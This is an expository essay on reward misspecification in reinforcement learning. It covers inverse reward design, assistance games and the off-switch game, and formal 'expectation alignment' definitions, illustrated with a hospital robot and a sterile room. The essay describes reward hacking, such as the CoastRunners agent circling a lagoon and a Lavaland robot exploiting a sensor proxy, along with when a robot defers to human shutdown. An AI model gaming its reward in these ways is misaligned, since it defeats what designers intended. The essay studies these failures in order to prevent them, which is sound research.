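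Defenders can answer that a stipulated true reward is still good enough for testing a method. If a penalty prevents hacking whichever of two rewards is the true one, it doesn't matter much which one the researchers chose. The max-min approach makes this explicit by requiring only a set of candidates that contains the true reward. This answer doesn't help a designer who wants to know whether a particular reward is wrong and has only their own judgement to compare it with.

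Finally, none of these definitions explains why the user made the mistake. The faults that Pan and colleagues distinguish describe how a proxy differs from the true reward, not how someone came to write it. Mechergui and Sreedharan trace many errors to users' false beliefs, and also describe cases in which no single reward gives the right behaviour both in the domain the user imagines and in the one where the agent works. A definition arguably need not explain the cause of an error, but knowing the cause can help an agent. A reward that someone wrote for one building contains information about what they wanted there, and an agent that knew how they came to write it could use that information in another building, even if nobody ever wrote down the true reward.

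## The written reward as evidence of what the designer wants

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose inverse reward design, a method for inferring what a designer wants from the reward she wrote, and compare it with the way people interpret language. If someone says that some of the apples are red, we usually conclude that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. An agent can likewise infer which goals would have led a competent designer to choose this reward over others for the environment she was considering.

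Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a written reward is useful even if the agent will not follow it literally, because people can often specify a goal when they could not demonstrate how to reach it. For example, nobody can work a jointed robot arm by controlling its motors directly. Treating the reward as evidence also makes the designer's job easier, since she only has to get the reward right for one environment.

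### The reward design problem

In a reward design problem, the designer has a true reward in mind, a domain $\tilde M$ in which she expects the agent to work, a set of proxy rewards she could write, and a model of how the agent will behave given each one. She wants the proxy that will lead the agent to earn the most true reward in $\tilde M$. The agent faces the inverse problem. It knows which proxy she chose and everything else about her problem except the true reward, which it has to infer.

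Designers make mistakes, so the method assumes only that better proxies are more likely. Let $V_r(\tilde r)$ be the value, under a candidate true reward $r$, of the behaviour that proxy $\tilde r$ produces in $\tilde M$. The probability that the designer writes $\tilde r$ is then

$$P(\tilde r \mid r, \tilde M) = \frac{e^{\beta V_r(\tilde r)}}{Z(r)}, \qquad Z(r) = \sum_{r'} e^{\beta V_r(r')}$$

The sum runs over every proxy she could have written. The number $\beta$ expresses how good she is at the job. At zero she picks a proxy at random, and at high values she almost always picks the best one. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior, the agent's belief about the true reward after seeing the proxy:

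$$P(r \mid \tilde r, \tilde M) \propto P(\tilde r \mid r, \tilde M)\,P(r)$$

Here $P(r)$ is the prior, the agent's belief before it saw the proxy.

### Two hypotheses about the sterile room

Suppose the hospital robot assigns equal prior probability to two possible true rewards. Both give 1 for reaching the ward, but the second also subtracts 1 for entering the sterile room. Suppose also that the nurse could have written only these same two rewards as proxies, and that $\beta$ is 5.

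In the building the nurse has in mind, the robot takes the corridor under either proxy, and the corridor is worth 0.656 whether or not the room is harmless. She is therefore equally likely to write either proxy under both hypotheses, so the plain reward does not change the robot's belief about the room.

The result would be very different if the nurse had known the robot could open the door. She would then have expected the plain reward to produce the shortcut, which is worth 0.81 if the room is harmless and −0.09 if it isn't. A competent nurse who cared about the room would hardly ever have written that reward.

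| What the nurse had in mind | Chance of the plain reward if the room is harmless | Chance of the plain reward if it costs 1 | Robot's belief that it costs 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Corridor and sterile room | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The same written reward thus leaves the question open in one case and nearly settles it in the other.

### Computing the posterior

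With two proxies, $Z(r)$ is a sum of two terms. In a realistic problem, the designer could have written any of an enormous number of proxies. To find the term for each one, the agent has to solve a planning problem to work out what it would have done under that proxy. The sum can't be ignored, because it differs between candidate true rewards. Standard sampling methods avoid computing the posterior's normalising constant, but they still need $Z(r)$.

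Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. One replaces the full set of proxies with a random sample $r_1, \dots, r_N$ and adds the candidate itself:

$$\hat Z(r) = e^{\beta V_r(r)} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\beta V_r(r_i)}$$

The extra term helps because the largest terms dominate a sum of exponentials, and this term is among the largest, since hardly any proxy produces better behaviour under $r$ than $r$ itself. The agent needs to plan only once for each sampled proxy and can reuse the resulting behaviour for every candidate.

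The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with an integral over trajectories, that is, over all the complete runs $\xi$ possible in the designer's domain:

$$Z(r) \approx \left(\int e^{r(\xi)}\,d\xi\right)^{\beta}$$

This turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique that infers a reward from behaviour. The agent computes how it would behave under the proxy in the designer's domain, then learns from that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it $\beta$ times. A larger $\beta$ represents greater trust in the designer.

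### Planning with an uncertain reward

The simplest way to use the posterior is to maximise expected reward, but this is the same as planning with the average of the candidate rewards. If the robot assigns a 10 percent probability to the room carrying a penalty of 1, the average reward has a penalty of 0.1. The short cut is then worth 0.72, and the robot takes it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use risk-averse planning. The robot draws a set of rewards from the posterior and picks the trajectory that does best under the worst of them. The short cut's worst case is −0.09 and the corridor's is 0.656, so the robot takes the corridor if its sample includes the harmful possibility. If that possibility has a probability of 10 percent, a sample of ten rewards misses it about a third of the time, while a sample of a hundred almost never does. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*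 (2023) varies the sample size, taking the worst case over 10 or 100 rewards, and also tries subtracting the variance from the average reward.

A planner can assume the worst-case reward for the whole trajectory or for each step separately. Planning for the worst case at each step is more cautious, since a different reward can be the worst each time. It also worked better in practice. A small sample of rewards is more likely to include at least one that penalises any given dangerous terrain than a single reward that penalises all of them.

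A subtler problem with worst-case planning is that it depends on where each reward's zero is. The posterior cannot determine the zero, because adding the same amount to every trajectory's reward leaves the posterior unchanged. If the robot measures every reward relative to the short cut's, the short cut is worth 0 under both hypotheses, while the corridor is worth 0.746 if the room carries a penalty of 1 and −0.154 if it is harmless. The corridor now has the lower worst case, so the cautious robot takes the short cut through the sterile room.

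The agent therefore needs a common reference point. It can give the start state the same value under every sampled reward, so that it tends to stay put when it is very unsure. It can use the behaviour that the proxy produced in the designer's domain, and so fall back on what the designer expected. Or it can use a summary of the rewards available across all trajectories. The second option worked best in the experiments, probably because the test environments resembled the designer's domain. It also gives the right answer in the hospital, where the reference is the corridor.

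### Lavaland

The experiments used Lavaland, a grid version of the earlier example of the engineer and the lava, in which the robot moves in four directions. The true reward adds a penalty for lava to the engineer's aims. The designer's map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, while the test maps were 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass. The baseline robot took the proxy literally. The experiments measured the fraction of runs in which a robot touched lava.

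In the side-effect condition, the robot could recognise lava, but the designer had never considered it. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour on her map, so inverse reward design left that weight uncertain and the robot avoided lava.

In the reward-hacking condition, the robot had two sensors that gave matching readings for all terrain on the designer's map but not for lava, which one registered as the target and the other as grass. The proxy reward used only the sensor that registered lava as the target, so a robot that follows the proxy literally may drive into lava to collect its reward. A robot using inverse reward design infers that a reward based on the other sensor would have done equally well on the designer's map, so it heads for a target that both sensors identify as one.

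Two harder conditions removed the terrain labels. Instead, the robot received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a different distribution for each kind of terrain. Lava had no label of its own. The intended scores were 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one condition, the designer fitted a reward directly to the numbers, using 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. In the other, she trained a classifier to recognise those terrains and based the reward on its output.

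Inverse reward design reduced contact with lava in both simple conditions, and the version with a directly fitted reward gave much the same pattern. The classifier version was much harder for every method. The classifier had to label each lava square as a familiar terrain, and it sometimes chose the target, which misled the literal robot. Its labels also left out much of what made lava unusual, so inverse reward design couldn't use that information. The paper's bar charts don't print values, so the ordering is clearer than the size of the gains.

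The experiments support the basic idea, but their design favoured it. No human wrote the rewards, and the researchers chose their planning method by comparing six versions on the same two simple conditions they later reported. Contact with lava is also an incomplete measure, because a robot that never moved would score perfectly.

### The price of caution

That omission matters because a worst-case planner avoids anything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. Suppose builders close the hospital corridor. The short cut has a worst case of −0.09 and staying put is worth 0, so the robot stays put and the ward gets no supplies. If the room was harmless all along, the robot has forgone a reward of 0.81.

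*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) has the agent ask the designer to choose from small sets of rewards, and learn from her choices. In the paper's example, Alice writes a reward for a program that buys her flights. She adjusts it until the program picks a $7 nonstop daytime flight, but forgets that she also dislikes overnight flights. Inverse reward design can't detect this dislike, because the program's choice would have been right whether or not she minded flying overnight. So the agent offers her two rewards that ignore stops, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight. Her choice of the second shows that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight.

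The advantage comes from comparing suboptimal behaviours. A perfectly rational designer who picks one of five proxies can give only five possible answers, but comparing them in pairs can reveal any of 120 orderings. In simulated flight shopping and grid navigation, small sets of proxies led to lower regret in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions, even when the sets were chosen at random. Choosing the questions well reduced regret further. But the designers were also simulated and answered according to the same formula that the agent used to interpret them, so real people's answers may be harder to interpret.

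Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, gather more evidence by having the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments. If her errors are independent, the likelihoods simply multiply:

$$P(r \mid \tilde r_1,\dots,\tilde r_N) \propto P(r)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde r_i \mid r, \tilde M_i)$$

Suppose the nurse writes a second reward, for a building where she knows the robot can open the sterile room, and includes the penalty. Under the earlier assumptions, the probability the robot assigns to the room's true penalty being 1 rises from 50 to 76 percent. It doesn't rise further because a nurse who thought the room harmless would lose only 0.154 by including the penalty, so she might have included it by mistake.

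In studies with grid maps and a robot arm, participants using this method took 51.4 percent less time on average than when they wrote one reward for all the environments, and the results had 69.8 percent less regret in new environments. The method helped most when each environment contained only some of the relevant features, and otherwise the two approaches performed about equally. In the grid study, though, the researchers showed participants the path the true reward produced and asked them to write a reward that would reproduce it. The study therefore tested how well people turn a known behaviour into numbers, and gives little evidence about whether a nurse would think of the sterile room.

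Recent work on language models uses a simpler form of caution. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) considers a system that generates several answers and returns the one with the highest learned reward, $\hat r$. The method subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, so the system instead returns the answer with the highest $\hat r - \lambda\alpha$, where $\alpha$ estimates the uncertainty in that answer's reward and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it is penalized. Like the Lavaland robot, the system avoids options whose reward it cannot trust, but it does not reason about what the designer intended by the reward.

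### Assistance games

In inverse reward design, a person writes a reward and the agent interprets it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had earlier proposed a broader model of the whole interaction, now usually called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state and on both their actions. Only the human knows $\theta$, the parameter that represents her preferences. The robot starts with a prior over $\theta$ and learns from what she does, which may include writing down a reward.

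In this model, the robot has no fixed reward of its own and aims only to maximise the person's. This avoids a flaw in simply copying the reward that a person's behaviour reveals. A robot that copied the reward of someone making coffee would seek coffee for itself, when it should learn to bring that person coffee.

The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach. In one example, she can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52 and the robot at first considers every value of $\theta$ equally likely. If she considers only her own production, she makes two paperclips. The robot concludes that she prefers paperclips and makes 90, and the total reward is 47.84. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but a robot that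 understands the signal makes 50 of each, and the total is 51.

Such signals work only if the robot interprets them as she intends. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a cooking task in which the human's best move is sometimes to wait, because picking up an ingredient would mislead the robot about the recipe she wants. A robot that expected her to work efficiently would misunderstand the pause. In a related task, Hadfield-Menell shows that strategies based on signalling can learn as well as possible when the two sides agree on what the signals mean, but can do arbitrarily badly when they don't.

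An assistance game can therefore still be misspecified, in its prior over $\theta$ or in its model of how the human behaves. Hadfield-Menell examines this in the off-switch game, in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person stop it. If the person always decides correctly, letting her decide is never worse for the robot, and it is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. But if the robot is certain about her preferences, deferring is optimal only if she never makes a mistake.

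Whether the hospital robot gains by asking for guidance depends heavily on its prior. Suppose it can ask the nurse before taking the short cut, and will take the corridor if she refuses. If it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the room should carry a penalty of 1, asking is worthwhile as long as she gives the wrong answer less than 35 percent of the time. If it thinks the chance is 1 percent, asking is worthwhile only if she is wrong less than 5 percent of the time. A robot that is wrongly confident that the room is harmless may therefore not consult the person who could correct it.

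Assistance games are also hard to solve. The 2016 paper reduced the task to a standard planning problem whose only hidden information is the world state and $\theta$, which is much easier than the general problem of this kind. But according to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work handled only small games with around ten or fewer reward parameters, whereas its own Minecraft-like game has about $10^{400}$ possible values of $\theta$. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes full solutions as still too slow to compute while a robot is running, and gives an exact method for cases where one step is enough to resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated interactions and finds efficient algorithms with an approximation factor of $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent of the optimum. It also proves that no efficient algorithm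 can guarantee a better factor unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Even with better algorithms, a strategy that is good for the wrong prior can still harm the person it is meant to help.

### What the agent has to know already

Inverse reward design has a similar weakness, because the true reward has to be among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use rewards that are weighted sums of features, and note that if the features were the red, green and blue values of each square, probably no weighted sum would come close to the true reward. If the hospital robot considers only rewards that depend on travel time and distance, it cannot infer that the room matters. More evidence may not help. In a model where a robot interprets a person's orders, Hadfield-Menell shows that the robot can go on making mistakes indefinitely if its model of her preferences omits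 something she cares about.

One partial answer is to let the agent consider more complicated rewards than the designer can write. This is possible because the inference depends only on the behaviour that each proxy produces, so the agent's candidate rewards need not match the proxies available to the designer. Mindermann and colleagues found that questions about simple weighted sums of features were enough to infer a true reward with hundreds of interactions between features. This makes the designer's task easier, but someone still has to choose a set of candidates that includes the true reward.

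The assumption that the agent knows the designer's environment is more troublesome. In Lavaland, the researchers supplied the designer's map. A hospital robot would have to know that the nurse was picturing a building without a usable sterile room. If it assumes instead that she knew about the door, it becomes 97 percent confident that the room is harmless, as the table above shows. Like inverse reward design, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the true reward as unknown, but it assumes that the proxy is independent of the agent's environment given the true reward. Inverse reward design is compatible with this assumption for the building where the robot works, but it requires the nurse to have fitted her reward to some other building that the robot knows about.

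A nurse who has the right building in mind, including the sterile room, may still write the plain reward because she forgets the effect of the discount. The robot then takes her mistake as evidence that she doesn't mind the short cut. The model allows for mistakes, but it assigns low probability to serious ones and does not represent a consistent misunderstanding. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave such systematic errors to future work.

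The boat race is harder still because the lagoon was already part of CoastRunners when the designers chose the game score as their reward. If an agent took the actual game as the designers' environment and assumed they had chosen the reward well, it would conclude that they approved of circling. To conclude correctly, it would have to start from the race as the designers imagined it, including how they expected an agent to behave. Mechergui and Sreedharan include those beliefs in their definition of misspecification.

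## Misspecification as a failure to meet the user's expectations

A user chooses a reward that they expect to produce a particular outcome, given their beliefs about the agent. The reward is misspecified if the agent's best behaviour under it produces a different outcome. For example, the researchers who trained an agent on the CoastRunners score expected it to finish the race, but it circled in a lagoon instead. We can therefore call their reward misspecified without knowing their true reward.

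Mechergui and Sreedharan turn this idea into a set of definitions, which they call expectation alignment. A shorter version of the paper, *Handling Reward Misspecification in the Presence of Expectation Mismatch* (Sreedharan and Mechergui, 2024), defines rewards as depending only on the state, not on the action, which matters for the main theorem.

### Agents that model what people believe about them

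The framework comes from human-aware AI, research on agents that take into account what people believe about the agents. Kambhampati (2019), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, starts from human teamwork, in which each person forms a rough picture of the other's goals and abilities, known as a theory of mind. An agent that works with a person therefore needs a model of the person and a model of what the person thinks the agent can do and wants to do.

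In his example, a commander directs a search-and-rescue robot from a distance. Both start with the same map, but the robot discovers that debris blocks the shortest path. It can clear the debris and follow the route the commander expects, or take the best remaining route and tell the commander about the blockage. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes both options in detail. An agent can conform to people's expectations or change them by explaining itself. A good explanation conveys the smallest correction to a person's beliefs that would lead them to expect the agent's behaviour, rather than the agent's whole model of the task.

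Sreedharan (2023), in *Human-Aware AI*, traces mismatched expectations to differences in what the person and the system know, how well they reason and what terms they use to describe the task. He proposes applying this account to value alignment next. The definitions of expectation alignment have one component for knowledge and one for reasoning, but reasoning has been studied less. Tulli, Vasileiou and Sreedharan (2024), in *Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making*, reviewed 46 recent papers and found that the overwhelming majority modelled what people know, while only a few modelled how people draw inferences.

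The commander and the robot have the same goal, and only the robot's route surprises the commander. Misspecification is harder to handle because the person's false beliefs also affect what they tell the agent to do.

### A cup of tea

Mechergui and Sreedharan first worked this out for goals instead of rewards in *Goal Alignment* (2023, published at AAAI 2024). Here, a goal is a list of facts that should be true at the end. The agent looks for a plan, which is a sequence of actions that makes them true, and the actions have no random effects. They chose this simple setting because most earlier researchers attributed misspecification to the difficulty of expressing wishes as a reward function. A goal has no numbers to get wrong, so any misspecification that remains must have another cause.

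In their example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot's shortest plan uses the nearest leaves, which are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard. The user wanted good leaves, but forgot to say so or never considered that the robot might use bad ones. The user also suggests fetching a ladder, climbing it, taking the good leaves from the cupboard and making the tea. The user does not know that the robot cannot climb ladders. But the robot can work out what this plan would have achieved if the user's beliefs had been true, and so learn that good leaves may be part of the goal. As far as the robot can tell, using a ladder may be part of the goal too.

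Let $G^H$ be the goal that the user states and $G^*$ the full goal. The stated goal is misaligned if the robot has some plan $\pi$ for which

$$G^H \subseteq \text{result}(\pi) \qquad\text{but}\qquad G^* \not\subseteq \text{result}(\pi)$$

Here $\text{result}(\pi)$ is the set of facts that hold after the robot carries out the plan in its actual domain. The stated goal contains only "the tea is made", while the full goal also contains "the leaves are good". The plan with the poor leaves achieves the stated goal but not the full goal.

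Asking the user for the full goal would not help much. Someone who wants tea would never think to add that it should contain water, because they cannot imagine making it any other way. But they could easily answer if the robot asked whether they would mind tea without water. *Goal Alignment* and its successors use such questions to recover what the user left out.

People leave out what they think is impossible, as the nurse did with the sterile room, but they also leave out what they think is bound to happen. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and expects to cross a river and walk through the city centre. If they want to see the river on the way, they have no reason to say so, because every route they know crosses it. The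 agent then sends them by metro. The paper calls a state that the agent must pass through to reach the goal a bottleneck state. The river crossing is a bottleneck state in the tourist's model but not in the agent's.

The goal definition is strict because it covers every plan that achieves the stated goal, not only the best one. Suppose crossing the sterile room took six moves and the corridor still took four. The goal "supplies at the ward" would be misaligned because a plan through the room exists, even though a robot looking for the shortest plan would never use it. Expectation alignment depends only on optimal behaviour, so the nurse's reward would satisfy it in that building.

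### The definitions

Expectation alignment distinguishes the domain the agent acts in, $D^R$ (R for robot), from the domain the user believes it acts in, $D^H$. The two have the same states and start state, but their actions, transition probabilities and discount factors may differ. In the hospital, the sterile room is a state in both domains, but the nurse believes that no action takes the robot there.

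The expectation set, $\mathbb{E}^H$, lists what the user requires. Each element has the form $\langle S_e, \mathcal{O}, k\rangle$, where $S_e$ is a set of states, $\mathcal{O}$ is one of the signs $<$, $>$, $\le$, $\ge$ and $=$, and $k$ is a number between 0 and 1. A policy satisfies the element in a given domain if its total occupancy of the states in $S_e$ stands in that relation to $k$. The nurse has two expectations:

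$$\langle\{\text{sterile room}\},\,=,\,0\rangle \qquad\text{and}\qquad \langle\{\text{ward}\},\,>,\,0\rangle$$

Whether a policy satisfies them depends on the domain.

| Policy | In the nurse's believed domain | In the robot's actual domain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the corridor | Satisfies both | Satisfies both |
| Try the sterile-room door | Never reaches the ward | Reaches the ward but enters the sterile room |

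Grouping states changes the meaning of an expectation. For example, the user expects the robot to reach at least one of two wards if a single element contains both, but to reach both if each ward has its own element.

The number $k$ is easy to interpret when it is zero and harder otherwise, because occupancy combines how often the robot visits a state with how soon. Ward occupancy is 0.066 on the corridor route and 0.081 on the short cut. An expectation of at least 0.07 would rule out the corridor, although the robot reaches the ward on every trip by either route. Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that occupancy limits can express any requirement that amounts to an ordering on how the agent should visit states, but they don't suppose that people think in such numbers. To require a sequence, such as the pharmacy before the ward, the state must include a record of where the robot has already been.

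One reason the user writes a reward instead of handing over the expectation set is length, since a few lines of code can assign a reward to a huge number of states. Another is that the set may include states that the user thinks the agent cannot reach, such as the sterile room, and so doesn't bother to mention. The nurse's false belief that the agent cannot reach the room would therefore lead her to leave it out of a list, just as it leads her to leave it out of her reward.

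The remaining component is the planning function, $\mathcal{P}^H$, which takes a domain and a reward and returns the set of policies that the user thinks the agent might follow. In the simplest version, which Mechergui and Sreedharan use for their algorithm, it returns all the optimal policies. Their appendix also describes a noisy version, in which the probability of a policy is proportional to $e^{\beta V^\pi}$ and the function returns the policies whose probability is above a threshold. Suppose the nurse considers only two policies, taking the corridor (worth 0.656) and standing still (worth 0), and $\beta$ is 5. Standing still then has a probability of 3.6 percent, so she has to allow for it if her threshold is 1 percent, but not if it is 5 percent.

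With these parts in place, the three central definitions are short.

- A reward $R$ is human-sufficient if every policy in $\mathcal{P}^H(D^H, R)$ satisfies every expectation in $D^H$.
- A human-sufficient reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal for it in $D^R$ violates at least one expectation there.
- A policy is expectation-aligned if it satisfies every expectation in $D^R$.

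If the nurse expects the robot to act optimally, her plain reward is human-sufficient, because the optimal policy in her believed domain takes the corridor. A reward of 0 everywhere would not be human-sufficient, because standing still would also be optimal. But the plain reward is misspecified, because the only optimal route under it in the robot's actual domain goes through the sterile room.

Any penalty above 0.171 for entering the room would have corrected the reward in both domains, because it would make the corridor the only optimal route. Penalties of 0.2, 1 and 50 would all work, since the reward is used here only to steer the robot. If the reward instead measured what the nurse cares about, these penalties would represent very different attitudes to the room.

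The corridor policy is expectation-aligned even though it earns 0.656 under the plain reward and another policy could earn 0.81. The definition mentions the written reward, but its condition doesn't use it. The agent must find an aligned policy or recognise that none exists. If builders close the corridor, the robot cannot both deliver the supplies and stay out of the sterile room. It should then report the conflict rather than choose which expectation to break.

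An aligned policy may still perform poorly. A robot that delivers on one trip in a thousand and otherwise stands still has a ward occupancy of 0.000066, which satisfies an expectation of more than zero. A user could demand more by setting a higher $k$, but the algorithm that Mechergui and Sreedharan propose handles only "never" and "at least sometimes". Tulli and colleagues are stricter in one respect, because they require every run that reaches the goal to pass through the unstated subgoals. A policy that crosses the river only occasionally would therefore fail.

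The planning function can explain the boat race failure even if the researchers' believed domain was correct, as it could have been, since the lagoon was part of the game. The researchers did not foresee that an agent would circle there, so their planning function returned only policies that finish the race. By that function, the game score was human-sufficient. If circling is optimal, the score is also misspecified, because the boat never reaches the finish. But this explanation works only if users can be wrong about how the agent chooses. In the simplest version of the planning function, users perfectly predict the optimal policies of their believed domain, so researchers with a correct picture of the game would have foreseen the circling.

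### When no reward is right in both domains

The nurse could have written a reward that was right in both buildings, though she had no reason to. According to Theorem 1 in Mechergui and Sreedharan, such a reward does not always exist. For some combinations of believed domain, actual domain and expectation set, every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. They claim this holds even if the user expects the agent to choose from only some of the optimal policies.

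Their proof reuses the example of the supervisor who mixes up two switches, believing that the left one leads to the safe end state when the right one does. The agent can no longer act once it reaches an end state, so if rewards attach to a state and an action, only the rewards for flipping the left switch and flipping the right switch matter. No choice of these two rewards works, because the left switch needs the higher reward under the supervisor's beliefs and the right switch needs it in the actual domain.

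The proof works only because the end states carry no reward. If they could, a reward of 1 for the safe state and 0 for everything else would be correct in both domains. An agent pursuing it would flip the left switch in the domain the supervisor believes in and the right switch in the actual one. The shorter version of the paper attaches rewards to states and so allows this solution, as do the experiments in the final version. The proof also has a small inconsistency. The framework calculates a state's occupancy by adding the occupancies of the actions taken there. If an end state has no actions, its occupancy is always zero, and no policy can satisfy the expectation of reaching the safe one. The proof therefore needs end states that count towards expectations but cannot be rewarded.

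Sreedharan and Mechergui sketch a different proof in the shorter version. The user wants the agent to visit a set of states, with a total occupancy above zero. The user believes that heading for some of those states risks slipping into a forbidden one, but in the actual domain, heading for the others carries that risk. They conclude that the user has to reward different states in each domain. But the user can reward all the wanted states and heavily penalize the forbidden one, which steers the agent towards whichever wanted states are safe in the domain it is in.

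Rewards on states are enough for any expectation of the form "never enter these states, and reach at least one of those", provided that some policy can satisfy it in each domain. A finite domain has finitely many deterministic policies, so those that ever enter a forbidden state all spend at least some share $\varepsilon > 0$ of discounted time there. Suppose the reward is 1 in the wanted states, $-M$ in the forbidden ones and 0 elsewhere, with $M$ greater than $1/\varepsilon$. The wanted states contribute at most 1 to a policy's normalised value, so any policy that enters a forbidden state has a value of at most $1 - M\varepsilon$, which is negative. A policy that satisfies the expectation has a positive value, so every optimal policy satisfies it. If $M$ is large enough for both domains, the same reward is right in both.

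A real conflict requires more complicated expectations, such as wanting two outcomes to each have some chance of happening. The following example is not from the paper, but it proves the theorem for all rewards that depend on states and actions. Suppose a hospital has one spare robot and wants each of two wards to have some chance of getting it. The robot chooses between two lifts, $a$ and $b$, and stays wherever it ends up.

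| Lift | Where the nurse believes it goes | Where it actually goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $a$ | Ward 1 or ward 2, with equal chances | Always ward 1 |
| $b$ | Always ward 2 | Ward 1 or ward 2, with equal chances |

Let $R(a)$ and $R(b)$ be the rewards for taking each lift, and let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the discounted value of everything that the robot earns after arriving at each ward. By the nurse's beliefs, only lift $a$ gives both wards a chance, so it must have the higher value:

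$$R(a) + \tfrac12(v_1+v_2) > R(b) + v_2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad R(a)-R(b) > \tfrac12(v_2-v_1)$$

In the actual building, only lift $b$ gives both wards a chance, and so

$$R(b) + \tfrac12(v_1+v_2) > R(a) + v_1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad R(a)-R(b) < \tfrac12(v_2-v_1)$$

No reward can satisfy both conditions. Adding a reward for arrival at a ward doesn't help, because $v_1$ and $v_2$ already include any such reward. Making the lifts equally good doesn't help either. Suppose the nurse is confident that the robot would choose lift $a$ in a tie. A reward that makes the lifts tie is then human-sufficient, but they also tie in the actual building, where lift $a$ is therefore optimal and never serves ward 2. Choosing a lift at random would give both wards a chance of being served, but it is optimal only when the lifts tie, and then always choosing lift $a$ is also optimal.

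The conflict disappears if a reward can depend on the whole transition (the state, the action and the next state). One such reward is 1 when lift $a$ brings the robot to ward 2 or lift $b$ brings it to ward 1, and 0 otherwise. Under the nurse's beliefs, lift $a$ is worth 0.5 (before discounting) and lift $b$ is worth 0. In the actual building, these values are reversed. This reward is right in both domains, but the nurse would have to reward lift $b$ for reaching ward 1, which she thinks is impossible.

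Theorem 1 is therefore true for the rewards the framework uses, but the two-switch example makes the problem look more common than the argument warrants. False beliefs about which action leads where are not enough to rule out a suitable reward, because a reward on outcomes can handle them. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that the user's expectations carry over from one domain to another even when no single reward does. That is correct in the lift example, where the nurse wants the same thing in both buildings. In the simpler cases, a suitable reward exists, but the user doesn't know enough to write it.

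### Slips, imperfect agents and ties

The definition of misspecification applies only to human-sufficient rewards, which leaves some bad rewards unclassified. In the case where a software bug removes the nurse's penalty, the robot receives a reward that, by her own beliefs, would send it through the sterile room. That reward is not human-sufficient, so strictly by the definition it isn't misspecified either. Mechergui and Sreedharan deliberately set such slips aside.

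The gap also includes errors in judging probabilities. They describe these errors as one source of misspecification, because people judge probabilities badly and may overlook an unlikely path that violates an expectation. But a reward is human-sufficient only if the policies satisfy the expectations in the user's believed domain, whether or not the user thinks they do. Suppose the nurse knows that the robot's steering is imprecise and that it occasionally drifts through an open door, but doesn't think this through when she writes the reward. Her reward is not human-sufficient, so the definition again doesn't cover it. If she knows about the sterile room but forgets it while writing, the definitions don't settle whether her reward is human-sufficient, because they don't specify whether the believed domain contains what she knows or only what she had in mind at the time.

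An easy repair is to drop the human-sufficiency condition and call any reward misspecified if an optimal policy for it violates an expectation in the actual domain. Mechergui and Sreedharan use almost these words when they introduce the definition informally. But an agent needs human-sufficiency to draw conclusions about the user's expectations from the reward. If a bug deleted the penalty, the robot would be wrong to infer that the nurse was content with the optimal policies. The best solution may be to keep the condition as an assumption of that inference and remove it from the definition.

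The definition also depends on optimal policies, whether or not the agent finds them. If the robot's training ends before it learns to open the door, it takes the corridor and satisfies the nurse, but her plain reward is still misspecified. If she includes the penalty and a badly trained robot enters the room anyway, the reward is not misspecified, although the robot's policy is not expectation-aligned. There is a good case for separating faults in the reward from faults in training, since a reward that works only because the agent is weak may fail with a more capable agent. Pan and colleagues found that some proxies did little harm with small networks but a great deal with larger ones.

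However, the definition allows the user to hold any belief about how the agent chooses, but assumes that the agent itself optimises perfectly. A user who correctly expects a limited agent to miss a loophole can write a reward that works well for that agent, yet the definition still counts the reward as misspecified. The noisy model in the appendix changes only the user's planning function. One could also give the agent a planning function that describes the policies its training is likely to produce, and define misspecification by those policies. Whether a reward is misspecified would then depend on facts about the agent that are often unknown before training.

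Under this definition, a reward is misspecified if even one of its optimal policies fails to meet the user's expectations. Suppose a robot starts in one corner of a four-by-four grid, moves in four directions, and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. It has 20 shortest routes, which tie as optimal. The user wants the robot to stay out of one of the other two corners but wrongly believes that a wall seals it off, and so writes no penalty. The reward is misspecified because one of the 20 routes passes through the forbidden corner. If passing through that corner took even one extra move, no optimal route would include it and the reward would not be misspecified.

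This strictness is reasonable when the forbidden state is dangerous, because the user cannot know how the agent will break a tie. It is also consistent with human-sufficiency, which requires every policy that the user anticipates to be acceptable. But the strictness means that the definition does not distinguish degrees of misspecification. A reward with one bad route out of 20 and a reward with only bad routes both count as misspecified, whereas regret under a true reward would at least measure how much the user stands to lose.

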